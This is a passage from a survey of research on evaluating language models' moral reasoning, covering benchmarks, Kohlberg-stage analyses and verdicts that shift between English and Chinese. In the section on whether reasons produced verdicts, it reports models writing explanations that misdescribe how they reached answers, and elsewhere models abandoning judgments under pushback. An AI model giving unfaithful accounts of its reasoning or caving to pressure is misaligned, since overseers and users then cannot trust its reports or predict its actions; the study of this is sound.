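Kilov and colleagues turned similar distinctions into five tasks. For each story, they asked six models and a group of ordinary people to identify the morally relevant features, divide 100 points among them by importance, say why each one matters, reach an overall judgment, and name any further information that would help. Other people (590 in the first experiment and 586 in the second) then compared two answers at a time and chose the better one on each task.

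Kilov and colleagues used the judges' choices to estimate a score β for each model. They used the Bradley–Terry statistical model, in which the probability that a judge prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(β_A − β_B)). They set the score of the human answers to 0.

In the first experiment, with 12 published vignettes, GPT-4o scored 0.33 on identifying relevant features, which means a judge would prefer its answer over a human's about 58 percent of the time. No model did significantly worse than people on any of the five tasks.

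In an appendix to the 2025 version of their paper, Kilov and colleagues explain how published vignettes make the relevant features obvious. The vignettes' writers leave out incidental detail, use loaded verbs such as "steal" or "lie", and end with an explicit choice. In one vignette, a policeman can start a project to remove graffiti, and the text states that this means covering murals of artistic value, so a model hardly has to work out the drawback.

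The second experiment used 12 unpublished stories with less loaded language and more irrelevant detail. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on identifying features fell from 0.14 in the first experiment to −0.35, which means judges would prefer its answer about 41 percent of the time instead of 53 percent. Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 also did significantly worse than people, while GPT-4o, o1 and Llama 3.3 did about as well as people. In the later tasks, no model differed significantly from people in giving reasons or drawing conclusions, and Gemini was better than people at naming missing information.

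The size of the reversal is uncertain because the models' scores are relative to the human answers. Kilov and colleagues picked the best of several human answers to each story but used each model's first answer. The second experiment also had new human respondents, so the models' lower scores may partly reflect better human answers. GPT-4o had reworded the new stories, which might have given it an advantage.

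More worryingly, professional philosophers did no better than other people on any task. Perhaps philosophical training doesn't help with everyday dilemmas, or perhaps ordinary judges don't recognise better moral reasoning. If the second explanation is right, their ratings of the models are doubtful too.

### Scoring reasons against a rubric

For *MoReBench*, Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2025) had experts specify in advance what good reasoning about each case should contain. The 53 experts, who had training or professional experience in moral philosophy, wrote 23,018 criteria for 1,000 scenarios. The criteria cover five things: identifying the relevant considerations, reasoning clearly, integrating the considerations logically, helping the user towards a decision, and avoiding harmful advice. Each criterion has a weight from −3 (a response should definitely avoid this) to +3 (it should definitely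 include this).

Chiu and colleagues describe the score as the total weight of the satisfied criteria divided by the total weight of all the criteria, ignoring minus signs. A response satisfies a negative criterion by avoiding what it describes. Suppose a rubric for the paternity case gives +3 for mentioning the child's needs, +2 for explaining whether doubt justifies a delay, and −3 for blaming the girlfriend for her addiction. A response that mentions the child's needs, says nothing about the delay, and doesn't blame the girlfriend scores (3 + 3)/8, or 75 percent.

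Chiu and colleagues also checked whether their rubrics favour one verdict. For 30 cases, two groups of experts wrote high-quality reasoning for opposite conclusions. The average scores were 0.53 and 0.55, which is not a significant difference. This is good evidence that researchers can judge reasons without first settling the verdict.

They then scored the thinking traces of 14 models, meaning the reasoning a model writes before its answer. On average, the traces satisfied 81 percent of the criteria on avoiding harm but only 48 percent of those on integrating considerations. (The paper's text gives 41.5 percent for the second figure, which doesn't match its results for the individual models.) Part of the gap may come from the scoring method, because a model can avoid bad advice by saying very little.

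One example of a low score for logic involves an AI chess tutor whose students rely on it too much shortly before a tournament. Gemini 2.5 Pro's response mentioned that the help could hinder learning, but not that this could also make the students play worse in the tournament. Some justifications were also shallow. On another dilemma, for example, Claude Opus 4.1's response announced "a balanced analysis that considers multiple ethical frameworks", while a much smaller Qwen model immediately discussed possible solutions and their consequences.

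It is hard to say how bad a score of about 50 percent is, because the paper's formula can be read in two ways. The experts' own high-quality reasoning averaged 0.53 to 0.55. If that is a share of the total weight, the models did about as well as the experts. But if the scale runs from −1 to 1, the experts satisfied about 77 percent of the weight and did much better than the models.

The rubrics also reflect a fairly narrow group of experts, about 89 percent of whom came from the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia or New Zealand. If the experts left out a consideration that matters elsewhere, such as what a son owes his parents, a model gets no credit for raising it. In their summary of the project, *MoReBench: Evaluating AI Moral Reasoning*, Handoko, Siegel and Lee (2026) acknowledge that the experts were mostly Western and suggest similar studies in other cultures.

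### Whether the rubrics underrate the models

In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) argue that the MoReBench results make models look worse than they are. They point out that the philosophers had to list everything a good analysis should contain, while the models had to write an analysis, and a sensible analysis leaves things out. Lazar is also an author of *Discerning What Matters* and *Beyond Verdicts*, so this is not a dispute between rival camps.

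They therefore had models write rubrics, as the philosophers had. On 100 cases, rubrics by Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 captured 84 to 89 percent of the content of the human rubrics, while the same models' ordinary responses scored only 68 to 72 percent. The models could evidently identify many considerations that their ordinary responses left out.

However, a rubric written by Llama 3.2 3B, a tiny model by current standards, captured 81 percent, while the model's own responses scored only 54. Zhu and Lazar conclude that even small models have enough moral knowledge. The test may instead be easy, because a general criterion such as "considers everyone affected" can count as capturing a more specific point.

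Zhu and Lazar's best-known figure is that model-written rubrics contain at least 2.26 times as many unique considerations as human-written ones. This ratio excludes everything the two rubrics share. Zhu and Lazar compared the rubrics of 11 models with human rubrics on 100 cases and counted 5,748 criteria that only the model had and 2,542 that only the human had, or about five and two per pair of rubrics. They chose the cases where the human rubrics seemed to have the most unique content, so the ratio over all cases may be higher.

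The models' lead came mostly from criteria about how to reason. The category of practical wisdom and framing, which includes advice such as connecting the reasons to the conclusion, had 2,559 model-only criteria and 542 human-only ones. Consequences, duties and roles together had nearly equal totals, with 1,448 model-only criteria and 1,330 human-only ones. Zhu and Lazar accept that some of the models' extra content may not count as substantive moral considerations. Also, a model that writes "connects the reasons to the conclusion" in a rubric doesn't necessarily do this in its own reasoning.

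Finally, Zhu and Lazar examined the wording of the human rubrics. Under MoReBench's instructions, a criterion should describe what most good responses would include, but GPT-5.4 classified 44 percent of the human criteria as too specific. Rewriting these criteria raised the average score of 13 models from 70.9 to 89.3.

Some of the original criteria were surely unfair, since a response can make a point well without using the expert's line of argument. But more general criteria are easier to satisfy. After the rewrite, Gemma 3 4B scored 89.0 and GPT-5.4 scored 89.9, so the test barely distinguished a very small model from a leading one. Some of the specific wording may have separated responses that applied a consideration to the case from those that merely mentioned it.

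Zhu and Lazar answer the charge that models don't know what matters in a dilemma. When asked to list the considerations, current models find most of those that philosophers find, and add others. Zhu and Lazar's results also cast doubt on some models' low scores in the original study. Gemini 2.5 Pro's thinking traces had the lowest score for logic in that study, but its responses had the highest overall score of the 13 models they compared, before and after the rewrite. For closed models such as Gemini, Chiu and colleagues usually had only summaries of the thinking, and short ones may have left out much of the reasoning.

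The results of Kilov and colleagues' second experiment still hold, because the MoReBench dilemmas are carefully prepared descriptions. Zhu and Lazar accept that a model could write excellent rubrics and still fail to identify what matters in a messier situation. They also say that rubrics can't properly test whether a recommendation coheres with the weighing behind it. The evidence on weighing is mixed, since it comes largely from the rewritten criteria.

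### Changing frameworks partway through

Some researchers treat a shift between ethical frameworks as a defect in reasoning. Hota and Jokinen did so when models used different frameworks for different dilemmas. Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, looked for shifts within a single answer. They had GPT-5, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B reason about 1,200 scenarios in four steps, and another model scored each step by dividing 100 points among five frameworks.

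The leading framework changed in 55 to 58 percent of transitions between steps, and only 16 to 18 percent of the answers kept the same one throughout. These changes don't necessarily mean the reasoning was chaotic, because the leading framework often had only about 35 of the 100 points and a modest change in emphasis was enough to replace it.

A separate experiment suggests that mixing frameworks can help. Six OpenAI models reasoned step by step through 100 scenarios. Their verdicts matched the benchmark labels 60.8 percent of the time when they could use any framework, and 53.4 percent of the time when the prompt fixed a single one. The second figure averages over all five frameworks, including any that suited the scenario badly. The experiment therefore shows that committing to an arbitrary framework lowers agreement with the labels, though committing to a suitable one might not.

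Three human readers gave shifting and stable reasoning nearly the same average coherence score, about 81 out of 100. Huang and colleagues caution that their rating form may have been too crude to detect a difference. They did find one possible drawback of shifting reasoning. When they argued against the models' judgments, the models changed position in 88 percent of trials that followed shifting reasoning and 68 percent of those that followed stable reasoning. This result comes from only 40 answers, each challenged three times.

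On this evidence, shifting between frameworks is not in itself a defect. Someone can reasonably begin with the girlfriend's rights and then ask what will happen to the child. The shift is a problem if the later step contradicts the earlier one or drops it without acknowledgment, and counting shifts can't show whether that has happened.

### The facsimile problem

A model that lists all the right considerations may be imitating good moral reasoning without understanding it. *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Haas, Bridgers and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) calls this the facsimile problem.

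The philosopher Joshua May, a co-author of the paper, explained its underlying distinction to UAB Reporter (2026), his university's news site. Moral performance is producing appropriate outputs, while moral competence is producing them because of morally relevant considerations.

The problem is serious because a model can answer a familiar question either by understanding it or by repeating what people usually write. Even an excellent answer to the trolley problem doesn't show which the model did. Haas and colleagues therefore call for adversarial questions that models haven't seen and can't answer correctly with an easy guess. One of their examples involves artificial insemination and a father who becomes a half-brother, a situation that is unlikely to have a stock answer.

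They also recommend changing one detail of a case at a time. Lying to a spouse is usually wrong but may be fine if it keeps a surprise party secret, so a competent model should change its verdict when the party is added but not when the lie moves from Monday to Tuesday. A model that imitates familiar discussions might pass one of these tests but is less likely to pass hundreds on unfamiliar cases.

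A model that responds to the relevant details in new cases and ignores the irrelevant ones has the part of competence that its users need. A sceptic could still say that the model is only imitating very well, though for most practical purposes this hardly matters. The facsimile problem is a good reason to distrust high scores on familiar dilemmas, including those from MoReBench, but the possibility that a model is imitating does not mean it has made an error.

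### The language of the highest stage

Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, argue that current models do imitate. They used the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development, which sort people by the reasons they give for their answers to dilemmas. In the most famous dilemma, a man called Heinz can save his dying wife only by stealing a drug he can't afford. The table gives an invented reason for each stage, with Kasat and colleagues' figures for human adults and the models.

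| Stage | Main concern | Reason in the Heinz case | Adults | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Punishment | "He'd go to prison." | about 5% | 0% |
| 2 | Self-interest | "He'd be lonely without her." | about 10% | 1% |
| 3 | Relationships and approval | "A good husband would do it." | about 15% | 3% |
| 4 | Law and social order | "Society can't work if people steal." | about 50% | 10% |
| 5 | Rights and the social contract | "Property laws exist to serve people, and she has a right to live." | about 15% | 55% |
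| 6 | Universal principles | "Anyone, in anybody's place, should put life before property." | about 5% | 31% |

Kasat and colleagues gave 13 models six classic dilemmas with three kinds of prompt, and had other language models assign the responses to stages. The two highest stages accounted for 86 percent of responses. The average stage was between 5.3 and 5.6 on every dilemma, and the type of prompt made no significant difference. Kasat and colleagues call this "moral ventriloquism" and think that training with human feedback taught the models to sound like mature moral reasoners, whatever the problem.

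The high stages are not in themselves evidence of error. A language model need not develop as a child does or reason like the average adult, and an adviser who appeals to people's rights isn't at fault just because most people appeal to the law. The human figures are also doubtful, because the Moral Machine experiment, which Kasat and colleagues cite as a source for them, recorded whom people would spare but not their reasons.

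The models may have given different answers even though their stage stayed constant. Kasat and colleagues describe the responses to different dilemmas as logically indistinguishable, but a stage is a very broad label. A model could defend Heinz by appealing to his wife's right to live and condemn a broken promise by appealing to mutual trust, and both responses could count as Stage 5.

A more direct sign of trouble is what they call moral decoupling, in which some models gave reasons from the highest stages but chose actions that seemed to belong to Stage 3 or 4. The gap was largest in GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B. Overall, though, reasons and actions were strongly associated (0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1), so most models' actions largely matched their reasons.

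If a model's explanation puts life before property but its verdict is that Heinz should not steal the drug, the verdict doesn't follow from the reasons. But people can defend either stealing the drug or refusing to steal it at any of Kohlberg's stages, so the action alone isn't enough to identify the stage of the reasoning. Someone might refuse because the theft would deprive another dying patient, which is a principled reason for what looks like mere obedience. A mismatch between the stages assigned to the reasons and the action is therefore only a hint of a defect, and establishing one requires reading the whole explanation.

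Kohlberg's stages are also poorly suited to comparing cultures. Reasoning at the highest stages appeals to individual rights, social contracts and abstract principles, which are central to Western liberal philosophy. Someone who argues carefully from duties to parents is likely to be scored at Stage 3 or 4, below someone who invokes universal rights without much thought. Filial piety is one of the five principles in Yu and colleagues' answer key, so a model could satisfy that key and still score low on Kohlberg's scale. John Snarey's 1985 review of cross-cultural research found the lower stages almost everywhere, but little or no reasoning at the highest stages in traditional village societies. That could mean moral development stops earlier there, or that the scale leaves out other mature forms of moral thought.

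Kasat and colleagues acknowledge that the theory is contested and say they use it only as a diagnostic. They also concede that this use may be circular, because developers train models to show the respect for rights and principles that the scale ranks highest. Evaluators can still use the stages to describe the kind of language a model uses, but not to show that one community's reasons are better than another's.

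### Whether the reasons produced the verdict

Even an explanation with none of the five defects may misdescribe how the model reached its verdict. Kasat and colleagues cite two studies of this problem outside ethics. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues showed that step-by-step explanations can leave out what determined a model's answer. In 2025, Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 often wrote reasoning that didn't reflect how they reached their answers.

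MINT describes a 2025 study by Samway and colleagues, who gave more than 50 models 640 versions of the trolley problem. The models appealed more to duties when they reasoned before giving a verdict, and more to consequences when they explained a verdict afterwards. The later explanations may be rationalisations. Reasoning first may also change how a model decides, since van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that asking for the explanation first changed many verdicts.

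Huang and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict the mix of moral frameworks in a reasoning step from the internal activity of two models. The classifiers did 17 to 22 percent better than a baseline that used only the step's number. But the activity was measured at the end of each step, just after the model had written the text. The classifiers may have detected what the model had written, which would reveal little about what led to the verdict.

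Whether a model's stated reasons influenced its choice matters more when the model acts on its own than when it gives advice. Someone who asks for advice can judge the reasons on their merits, and a good argument is useful even if it didn't influence the model's answer. When a model acts on its own, people need its reasons mainly to predict what it will do next, and reasons that played no part in the choice are a poor guide. Researchers can test whether a stated reason played a part by changing the feature that the model cites. If a robot's explanation for helping a child before a grandparent is that the child's need was more urgent, they can make the grandparent's need more urgent and see whether the robot still helps the child first.

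## Is a verdict that changes with the language an error?

A model that condemns the parents' ultimatum in English and supports it in Chinese has made an error if errors are defined as contradictions, but it may have adapted properly if they are defined as mismatches with a community's moral views.

Data won't resolve the moral part of this dispute, but researchers can test the factual claim that a model has adapted to its readers.

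### What each view would have to find

Researchers can show that language causes a model to contradict itself only if the model gives opposite verdicts on translations of a story that have no morally important differences. It must also do this more often than when the story is reworded within one language.

Showing adaptation also requires people's judgments. Suppose the majorities of English and Chinese speakers disagree on 15 of 100 stories, and a model's verdict flips between the languages on 20. If the flips are unrelated to the human disagreements, the model will flip on about 3 of those 15 stories by chance. If it flips on 12 of them, each time in the same direction as people, it is clearly tracking something about the two communities. Its other 8 flips are on stories where the majorities agree, so they are errors whether or not verdicts should vary with the community. The flip rate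 is 20 percent in both cases, so it can't distinguish adaptation from chance.

### The language of the story and the language of the reasoning

A model that reads a story in Chinese usually reasons in Chinese too, so comparing its verdicts on the Chinese and English versions can't show whether the story's language or the reasoning language made the difference. Li and colleagues separated the two by also testing mismatched combinations, such as an English story with Chinese reasoning. In the paternity case, the model condemned the parents when it reasoned in English and supported them when it reasoned in Chinese, whichever language the story was in.

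The study used 847 stories from the Reddit forum and 1,048 adapted from CMoralEval and rewritten in the same first-person style. Language models translated the Reddit stories into Chinese and the CMoralEval stories into English. Nine models judged whether the narrator had acted wrongly, and each was tested in all four combinations of input and reasoning language. Four more models were tested only with input and reasoning in the same language, because two would not reason in Chinese and two do not write out their reasoning.

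Let Y(s, r) be the percentage of stories in which a model blames the narrator, with the story in language s and the reasoning in language r. The two effects are

input effect = ½ (|Y(Chinese, English) − Y(English, English)| + |Y(Chinese, Chinese) − Y(English, Chinese)|)

reasoning effect = ½ (|Y(English, Chinese) − Y(English, English)| + |Y(Chinese, Chinese) − Y(Chinese, English)|)

Ernie 4.5, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, had these rates of blame on the Reddit stories:

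| | English reasoning | Chinese reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| English story | 54.9 | 33.7 |
| Chinese story | 57.4 | 30.9 |

Its input effect is (2.5 + 2.8)/2, or about 2.7 points, and its reasoning effect is (21.2 + 26.5)/2, or about 23.9 points.

Ernie is an extreme case. Across the nine models, the reasoning effect averaged 7.16 points and the input effect 3.46 points on the Reddit stories. The figures for the Chinese stories were similar, at 6.88 and 3.34 points.

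The rates that Li and colleagues list for individual models don't reproduce these averages. Averaging them gives an effect of about 11.3 points for reasoning language and 7.2 for input language on the Reddit stories, and about 6.2 and 2.0 on the Chinese stories. Some of the listed rates are probably wrong. Changing only the reasoning language reportedly moves Grok 4's rate of blame by 19 points but flips only 12 percent of its verdicts, and a rate can't move much further than the share of verdicts that flip. Reasoning language has the larger effect in both sets of figures, but the two-to-one ratio is uncertain.

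Both effects also measure net changes. If a Chinese translation makes a model harsher on 50 stories and more lenient on 50 others, its rate of blame stays the same although 100 verdicts have changed. Changing the input language flipped an average of 18 percent of verdicts on the Reddit stories and 16 percent on the Chinese ones, while changing the reasoning language flipped 18 and 13 percent. But reasoning in Chinese tended to push verdicts in one direction. On the Reddit stories, 68 percent of the flips it caused went from blaming the narrator to not blaming them.

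These flip rates aren't obviously higher than those caused by rewording. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva changed 24 percent of verdicts by retelling English stories from a different point of view, though with other models and five possible verdicts instead of two. Li and colleagues ran each combination once and did not include a reworded English version, so some of their flips may have little to do with the use of Chinese.

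### What else changed besides the language

Li and colleagues set the reasoning language with an instruction that begins "You are a native Chinese speaker who thinks exclusively in Chinese", or its English equivalent. This assigns the model an identity as well as a language, and Ernie's results suggest that the identity matters. On the Chinese stories, Ernie always reasoned in Chinese, even when instructed to reason in English. Yet it blamed the narrator in 43.6 percent of cases under the English instruction and 31.5 percent under the Chinese one, so something about the instruction other than the reasoning language must have made the difference.

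For the six models that nearly always followed instructions, the reasoning effect was 5.2 points and the input effect was 3.5, so the finding still holds but is weaker. In a small follow-up on 30 stories, Li and colleagues told three models to answer in Chinese but apply the same principles as in English. This reduced the number of flipped verdicts only slightly, by about four stories for Ernie and one each for Qwen and Claude.

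The translations also changed more than the language. The prompts asked for cultural adaptation where appropriate, and in one story YouTube became the Chinese app Little Red Book and a text message became a WeChat link. Readers of that version will assume the family lives in China. A different verdict on it isn't clearly a contradiction, because the story now seems to be about different people.

Li and colleagues repeated the experiment on the Reddit stories using Google Translate. The average drop in blame from the all-English to the all-Chinese condition shrank from 5.6 to 2.6 points. A smaller drop would be expected if the cultural adaptation had contributed to the original one, but the difference between the two translations was not statistically significant. The reasoning effect remained about twice as large as the input effect.

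### Four stability types

Li and colleagues sort the nine models by two measures. The first is the flip rate between all-English and all-Chinese conditions, taken from whichever set of stories gives the higher figure. They count a rate of 21 percent or more as high because that was the median.

The second is the sensitivity ratio, which divides the flips caused by changing the reasoning language by those caused by changing the input language. A model with a ratio below 0.8 is more sensitive to the input language, one above 1.2 is more sensitive to the reasoning language, and one in between is balanced. A model's pattern is consistent if its ratio falls in the same band on both sets of stories.

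| Type | Flip rate | Pattern | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherent | Low | Consistent | DeepSeek R1 |
| Context-sensitive | Low | Changes | Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, GLM-4.6 |
| Unstable | High | Consistent | Ernie 4.5, Qwen3, Nemotron Nano, Magistral Medium |
| Volatile | High | Changes | GPT-OSS-20B |

The types are meant to guide deployment. Standard testing may be enough for a coherent model. A context-sensitive model needs testing on material from the culture where people will use it. An unstable model fails in a predictable way that further training might fix, and a volatile one needs broader work.

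Few of these labels are secure. GPT-OSS is the only volatile model, and its flip rate is exactly 21.0 percent. Raising the lower cutoff for the sensitivity ratio from 0.80 to 0.85 would change the labels of four of the nine models. Grok and GLM would become coherent, GPT-OSS would become unstable, and Magistral would become volatile. Li and colleagues say their thresholds are only illustrative and that users should set their own.

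The category names also fit the view that verdicts should stay consistent across languages better than the view that they should adapt. "Unstable" sounds like a fault, but a model that perfectly matched the judgments of two very different communities could easily land in that category. Li and colleagues leave open whether consistency or adaptation is the goal, and the typology does not record whether a changed verdict brought the model closer to anyone's judgment.

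### Harsher verdicts or different priorities

If a model adopted Chinese moral priorities when it reasoned in Chinese, the considerations that drive its verdicts should change. Li and colleagues tested this with a logistic regression for each model and language combination:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + Σ β_d x_d

Here p is the probability that the model blames the narrator, and x_d is how strongly moral foundation d figures in the narrator's own outlook, from −2 to 2. Authority is split into family and institutional authority, which makes seven dimensions. Each β_d is the weight of one dimension, and β₀ is the model's baseline harshness.

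For Ernie on the Reddit stories, β₀ fell from 0.22 in English to −0.94 in Chinese, which lowers the probability of blame from 55 to 28 percent for a story that scores 0 on every dimension. Ernie's weight for care hardly moved, from −0.76 to −0.80. Across the models, the order of the weights was much the same in both languages, with an average rank correlation of 0.88. Li and colleagues call this "calibration drift" without "value drift", meaning that the models changed how harshly they judged more than what they prioritised.

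This seems to conflict with the paternity story, where the emphasis moved from equality to loyalty. But Li and colleagues chose their detailed examples because the moral emphasis changed a lot, so those cases are probably unusual. The regression is also limited because language models supplied the scores and agreed with each other only moderately on most dimensions. Still, it gives little support to the idea that models switch to a Chinese moral outlook.

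Greater leniency in Chinese could be an adaptation if Chinese speakers were more lenient. The Chinese stories allow a rough check because their labels come from CMoralEval's Chinese annotators, who found fault in half of the cases. On average, the 13 models blamed the narrator in about 33 percent of these stories in English and 29 percent in Chinese. Twelve of the 13 were more lenient in Chinese, so the switch mostly moved the models further from the annotators' rate of blame.

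That doesn't settle the matter, because Li and colleagues filtered the stories heavily, which may partly explain the 50 percent rate. A better check would be to compare each verdict with its label and see whether they agree more often in Chinese.

### People judge differently in a foreign language

Li and colleagues suggest that the shifts may not be a failure of alignment, because bilingual people's moral judgments also depend on the language. The best-known evidence concerns the footbridge dilemma, in which pushing a heavy man off a bridge would stop a train about to kill five people. Costa, Foucart and colleagues (2014), in *Your Morals Depend on Language*, gave this dilemma to 725 native speakers of English or Spanish who had learned the other language. Of those who read it in their native language, 18 percent would push the man, compared with 44 percent of those who read it in the foreign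 one. When they only had to pull a switch to divert the train towards one person, the language made no difference (81 and 80 percent would pull it).

The change came from using a foreign language, whichever language that was, and not from culture. English speakers were more willing to push the man off the footbridge in Spanish (40 percent) than in English (18 percent), and Spanish speakers were more willing in English (47 percent) than in Spanish (19 percent). In their own languages the two groups gave almost the same answers, so a model that adapted perfectly to both groups would not change its verdict between languages.

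Costa and colleagues think that a foreign language dulls the emotional reaction to pushing someone. Geipel, Hadjichristidis and Surian (2015), in *The Foreign Language Effect on Moral Judgment*, found the same shift in the footbridge dilemma, but the weaker emotions did not explain it.

Later work makes the effect look smaller and narrower. *Moral foreign language effect and its moderating variables* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) combined 97 results from 19 papers and 9,672 participants, and found an average effect of 0.23 standard deviations. The effect was 0.32 for dilemmas like the footbridge, and there was no reliable effect for everyday moral judgments. A second meta-analysis, *Not all bilinguals are the same* (Stankovic, Biedermann and Hamamura, 2022), confirmed the effect for footbridge dilemmas and found that more proficient speakers made fewer utilitarian choices. *Meanness trumps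 language* (Flexas, López-Penadés and colleagues, 2023) found no effect in 52 students who had spoken both Catalan and Spanish from an early age.

The parallel with language models is therefore weak. Most of Li and colleagues' stories are everyday conflicts, the kind for which Zhu and colleagues found no reliable foreign-language effect in people. It is also unclear what would count as a foreign language for a model. Ernie and Qwen, both from Chinese companies, became more lenient in Chinese, as most of the Western models did.

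Even a close parallel wouldn't make the shifts acceptable, because Costa and colleagues regard the language as irrelevant to whether one should push the man.

### Trolley problems in 107 languages

A comparison of only two languages can't show whether shifts correspond to cultural differences. For *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (2025), Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues wrote 460 dilemmas about a self-driving car, based on the Moral Machine, and used Google Translate to produce 107 language versions. The dataset, MultiTP, presents every dilemma with its options in both orders.

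For each of 19 models and each language, they calculated how often the model spared humans over pets, more lives over fewer, women over men, the young over the old, the fit over the less fit, and people of higher over lower status. These six shares form a vector p, and misalignment is its distance from the corresponding human vector:

misalignment = ‖p(human) − p(model)‖

The distance runs from 0 to √6, or about 2.45. Only three models, all from the Llama 3 family, scored below 0.6.

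Every model's answers varied with the language, but the differences did not follow familiar cultural groupings. Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues grouped languages by the answers of Llama 3.1 70B, the model whose answers were closest to people's overall. English was grouped with Finnish and Chinese, and Hungarian with Kazakh and Uyghur. The model valued animals' lives more in a group that included Georgian and Filipino than in the other groups. These groups probably do not reflect shared moral traditions. Rewording may explain part of the variation. In a test of two Llama models on five paraphrases, at least four answers agreed for 76 percent of the items, so there was considerable inconsistency even within a single language.

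For most models, misalignment did not correlate significantly with a language's number of speakers. Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues conclude that models don't serve less common languages worse. This contrasts with the English advantage on UniMoral, but both results can hold, because a language can have many speakers and little training text, and a model can be equally far from people's preferences in every language.

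Their misalignment score also can't show whether a model adapts, for example by favouring the young more strongly in languages whose speakers do so.

Aksoy (2024), in *Whose Morality Do They Speak?*, compared four models with people on the moral foundations questionnaire MFQ-2, in Arabic, Chinese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Russian and Spanish. The human answers came from earlier research with the same questionnaire. This is the right kind of comparison because people and models responded to the same statements in each language. The models, all now old, included GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.1. Some adapted to different contexts, and others showed biases that Aksoy links to their training data.

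### A language is not a culture

Even if a model's verdicts in Spanish matched those of Spanish speakers, someone would still have to choose which Spanish speakers to compare it with. Spain and Mexico share a language but not all their norms, and MultiTP uses the same Spanish text for both countries. Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues concede that this makes their conclusions about countries unreliable.

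Many people also write to a model in a second language. If a nurse from Kerala asks in English for advice about her parents, a model that takes its norms from the language will apply American norms instead of those of her own culture.

The more countries share a language, the riskier it is to infer a writer's culture from it. A person writing in Japanese very probably lives in Japan, but one writing in English could be almost anywhere.

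Even when a model infers the user's culture correctly, that culture may not be the relevant one. In another of Li and colleagues' Reddit stories, a couple with a sick child have lost their apartment to medical debts and are staying with the wife's sister. The hosts object when the couple shower together. A model faulted the hosts for imposing a needless restriction when the text and reasoning were in English, but sided with them when both were in Chinese, partly because "shared bathing can cause awkwardness in Chinese family culture". The story came from an English-language forum, and the original contains no reference to China. A Chinese reader asking whether an American host was unkind would get an answer based partly on Chinese family norms.

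A user can avoid the guesswork by naming a culture or tradition in the prompt. Two evangelical organisations, Évangile21 and The Keller Center for Cultural Apologetics, ran the *Benchmark Chrétien de l'IA 2026* on 46 models and scored the answers against their own understanding of Christian ethics. In the benchmark report, Graham and Noble (2026) give the example of asking whether adultery is wrong if one's spouse fully consents, and then whether it is wrong "in Christianity". The average ethics score was 2.3 out of 5 without such a phrase and 3.9 with it.

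The models could evidently produce much of the content the organisations wanted, but mostly left it out unless prompted to include it. Graham and Noble say they don't expect secular companies' models to give Christian answers by default. The two answers about adultery needn't conflict, because the second question is about what a religion teaches, and a model can report that accurately without endorsing it. Other Christians might score the same answers differently, particularly on sexual ethics.

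Naming a culture works less well when a model has to make the choice itself. In Ng and Kasneci's robot scenarios, naming the country did not bring the models closer to the human order.

When a prompt names no tradition, a model could mention one that seems relevant without assuming that the user shares it. Axios' *AI stumbles on questions of faith* (2026) reports that researchers from four American universities with religious roots recommend roughly this for questions of faith. In the shower case, the model could say in both English and Chinese that hosts may set rules, that the couple did no harm, and that families view shared bathing differently.

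### Comparing a model's shift with a human shift

The factual part of the dispute needs judgments of the same parallel items by speakers of each language. For each story, researchers could calculate a human shift, h, and a model shift, m:

h = share of Chinese speakers who blame the narrator − share of English speakers who do

m = share of the model's Chinese runs that blame the narrator − share of its English runs that do

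If the model adapts, m should rise and fall with h from story to story. If m is about −0.06 on every story, whatever people think, the model is simply more lenient in Chinese. If m varies a lot but is unrelated to h, the flips are ordinary inconsistency, not cultural sensitivity.

UniMoral nearly provides the human half of this, but its three judges per language are far too few to measure a shift. Suppose 60 percent of people in each of two communities prefer the same action. A panel of three will choose that action by majority about 65 percent of the time, so panels from the two communities will disagree on about 46 percent of items even though the communities don't differ. With 100 judges per language, the margin of error on h is still about 14 points for a single story, though many stories together would show whether m follows h.

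The judges should read the stories in their first language, or the foreign-language effect could look like a cultural difference. They should also come from a stated place, such as Mexico City, rather than being identified only as "Spanish speakers". A smaller group of Chinese speakers who read the English version would help show how much of the shift in human verdicts comes from the wording.

The value of h may well be small for most stories, as it was for English and Spanish speakers on the footbridge dilemma. If so, a model whose verdict changes with the language on a fifth of those stories is making mistakes on either view.

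## Do the error categories describe the model or the test?

A model might judge a set of cases sensibly in English but answer "permissible" to every one of them in Hindi because it mishandles the answer format. Its verdicts would then differ between the two languages on many items, and FAULT would classify each difference as an asymmetric judgment. A developer who interprets that label as evidence of moral bias may search the training data for the cause, when the error is in how the model formats its answers.

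How easily such a mistake happens depends partly on where the categories came from.

### Three ways to build a typology

Researchers can turn a theory's distinctions into categories, define each one, and have people or an LLM judge sort the answers. Kasat and colleagues did this with Kohlberg's stages. Because the definitions are written before anyone sees the data, nobody can tailor them to the results. But every answer has to fit one of the theory's categories, so a careful argument from duties to parents can rank below a careless appeal to rights.

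Song, Han and Goodman (2026), in *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, built a typology of this kind from published research. They sort failures by the kind of reasoning involved and the kind of failure. The reasoning can be informal (everyday intuition), formal (logic, mathematics and code) or embodied (dealing with a physical environment). A fundamental failure comes from how language models work and affects many tasks, a limitation affects a particular domain, and a robustness issue appears when small changes to a question make a model fail where it had seemed to do well. They place moral failures under informal reasoning and class them as limitations that also cause robustness problems. Among moral failures, they separate inconsistencies, such as verdicts that change with the wording or the language, from disparities between models' judgments and people's.

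The typology's definition of a failure fits the inconsistencies better than the disparities. It covers responses that diverge significantly from expected "logical coherence, contextual relevance, or factual correctness", but a model can disagree with most people about a dilemma while meeting all three criteria. A typology built from the literature can also include only failures that someone has looked for and published. Most of the moral results in this one date from 2023 to 2025.

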